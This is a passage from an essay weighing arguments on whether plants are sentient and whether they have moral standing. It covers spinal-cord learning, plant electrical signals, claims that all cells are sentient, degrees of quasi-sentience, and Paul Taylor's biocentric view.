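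In *Cognition is not evidence of sentience* (2023), the plant scientist Bennett, who is undecided about plant cognition, finds the inference from cognition to sentience very weak. Bennett reduces it to "because X exists, we cannot rule out that Y exists", and holds that no amount of evidence for cognition in plants could be evidence that they feel anything.

This is too strong as a general rule. An observation supports a hypothesis if it is likelier when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If some ability turned up in animals that clearly have feelings and almost never elsewhere, finding it in a plant would be some evidence. Bennett is right about the abilities that plants have actually shown, because they also occur where feeling is unlikely. *Debunking a myth* describes experiments on rats whose spinal cords had been cut off from the brain. The cord learned by association that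 a shock to the leg came before a shock to the tail. In another experiment, the leg learned to stay raised because lowering it brought a shock. Few people think that a severed cord feels anything. (The same result makes associative learning a less comfortable test of intelligence, unless the test is for whole organisms.)

According to Terrill and Veit's *Better to be a Pig Dissatisfied than a Plant Satisfied* (2024), Segundo-Ortin and Calvo later agreed that cognition does not by itself imply sentience. In their reply to the commentaries, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo also warned against double standards, since scientists infer feelings in animals from behaviour.

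The philosopher Leonard Dung applied the standards common in research on animal sentience and found that the behaviour of plants falls short. A 2021 review of octopuses, crabs and their relatives, conducted for the British government by a team at the London School of Economics, illustrates the kind of evidence that is missing. Plants automatically fail three of its eight criteria, which concern nerves and brains, so the complaint about double standards has some merit. But other criteria concern behaviour, such as whether an injured animal seeks out a painkiller. In an experiment by Robyn Crook, octopuses injected with acid came to avoid the chamber where they had been injected and to prefer one where they had received a local anaesthetic. No plant has done anything comparable. Dung adds that if plants did meet some of the criteria, it would be unclear whether plants are sentient or the criteria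 are poor.

### Whether plants have the right structures

In *Debunking a myth*, Jon Mallatt and colleagues use anatomy to argue against plant consciousness. In their account, consciousness in animals depends on signals that pass back and forth between many neurons. Each neuron in a human brain connects with about 10,000 others, and researchers can record the returning signals. In plants, researchers have recorded electrical signals travelling outwards but none returning. The vessels that carry these signals are mostly unbranched. Cross-links do form between vessels, but not in young stems or seedlings, which already show much of the behaviour that supporters of plant consciousness cite as evidence.

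Pain is the experience that would matter most, so Mallatt's group examined the electrical signal that spreads through a plant after a wound. Even the slow pain fibres in people carry signals at least 500 times faster. A plant needs at least ten minutes before it can produce another signal, and the signal fades as it spreads and varies considerably in strength. Neurons can encode the severity of an injury in the rate of their impulses, which the plant signal could hardly do. The group also rejects the idea that plants have a brain in the root tip. In maize, growth pushes all the cells out of the supposed command centre about every five hours, which would leave no stable network.

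These arguments are strong against the claim that plants have something like a nervous system, but weaker against the claim that plants feel in some quite different way, because nobody knows which features of a brain produce experience. Mallatt's group also relies on behaviour when it suits the argument, treating the detours of the jumping spider *Portia* as a mark of consciousness because they require planning. Bennett's rule would forbid that inference too. The critics judge planning to be better evidence of consciousness than anything a root does, which seems fair, although planning a route is not obviously a feeling either.

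### The claim that every cell is sentient

The psychologist Arthur Reber and the plant biologist František Baluška skip the comparison with animals. They hold that sentience began with the first cells and that all cells still have it. If so, plants are sentient, but their sentience is no more remarkable than that of yeast.

Mallatt and colleagues object that this treats having a receptor as having a perception. They also think Reber and Baluška wrongly assume that a cell's behaviour must be either robotic or conscious, when ordinary chemistry can make it flexible. It is also unclear how trillions of sentient cells would add up to one person. Brain damage changes what people experience, but someone who loses a leg, and billions of cells with it, remains fully conscious. Reber suggested that the body's cells transferred part of their consciousness to the nervous system when it evolved, and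 admitted that this is speculative. There seems to be no way to test it.

Supporters also pointed to cells that find their way through mazes, but a 2020 study of soil amoebas and human cancer cells gives a simpler explanation. The cells break down the attractant around them as they crawl, which creates a gradient ahead of them. A short dead end soon runs out of attractant, while a passage that leads to the source is constantly refilled, so the cells can choose the right turning before they reach the end of either. This removes a reason for thinking that the cells feel, though it does not prove that they feel nothing.

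### From sentience to moral standing

The third premise also needs care, because some feelings may not matter ethically. The philosopher Josh Milburn distinguishes pleasant and unpleasant feelings, such as pain and fear, from neutral sensations, such as sensing the difference between light and dark. On his view, only the pleasant and unpleasant ones matter ethically, so evidence that plants sense something would not be enough. Milburn adds that even if plants could suffer, veganism would probably still cause the least harm. The usual reason is that farm animals eat far more plants than people would need if they ate the plants themselves. Teya Brooks Pribac worries that calling plants sentient without evidence of pleasant or unpleasant feelings could trivialise the sentience of animals.

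Terrill and Veit look for a compromise. They hold that sentience comes in degrees, that moral standing rises with it, and that plants may have a faint "quasi-sentience" that gives them a little standing. They suggest assigning plants so low a value that even a large number of them would count for less than a few animals, though a whole forest might count for more than one pig.

The difficulty is that the conclusion depends entirely on how much weight each plant is given. A hectare of wheat holds roughly two million plants. If each counts for a millionth as much as a pig, harvesting the hectare is as bad as killing two pigs. If each counts for a billionth, the harvest hardly matters. No measurement supports one value over the other, and Terrill and Veit choose a low one partly because it preserves the priority of animals over plants. That priority may be right, but it then comes from a prior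 conviction rather than from evidence about plants.

Intelligence could also matter without sentience. Terrill and Veit mention the philosopher David DeGrazia's thought experiment about angels who act on principle but have no feelings, and who might still have an interest in being left alone. These imagined angels have reasons and aims in a sense that no one has shown in a plant root. Intelligence is clearly not necessary for moral standing, since a newborn baby can solve very few problems and its pain matters as much as anyone's.

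### Respect for living things without feelings

Some people think that plants matter whether or not they feel anything. Since 1992 the Swiss constitution has required laws on gene technology to respect the dignity of living beings, a phrase that covers plants. In 2008 the government's ethics committee on the subject tried to say what this means. Its members agreed that it is wrong to harm plants for no reason, as when a farmer who has mown a field to feed the cows knocks the heads off wild flowers on the way home. Some members thought this was wrong because of what it shows about the farmer, and others because of what it does to the flowers.

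The best-known defence of the second answer is the American philosopher Paul Taylor's *Respect for Nature* (1986). Taylor argued that every organism has a good of its own. Drought is bad for a tree and rain is good for it, even if the tree is aware of neither. Critics object that rust is bad for a car in the same way, and that nobody owes anything to a car. Taylor replied that a machine's purposes come from the people who made it, while an organism's are its own. This is close to the idea that a self-producing thing has something at stake.

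Whether or not that answer succeeds, it does not depend on intelligence. A dandelion that could not adjust its growth to shade would still have a good of its own. Taylor's view also raises a problem that the argument from sentience mostly avoids. Because Taylor gave all living things equal worth, he needed further principles to explain why people may kill plants for food.
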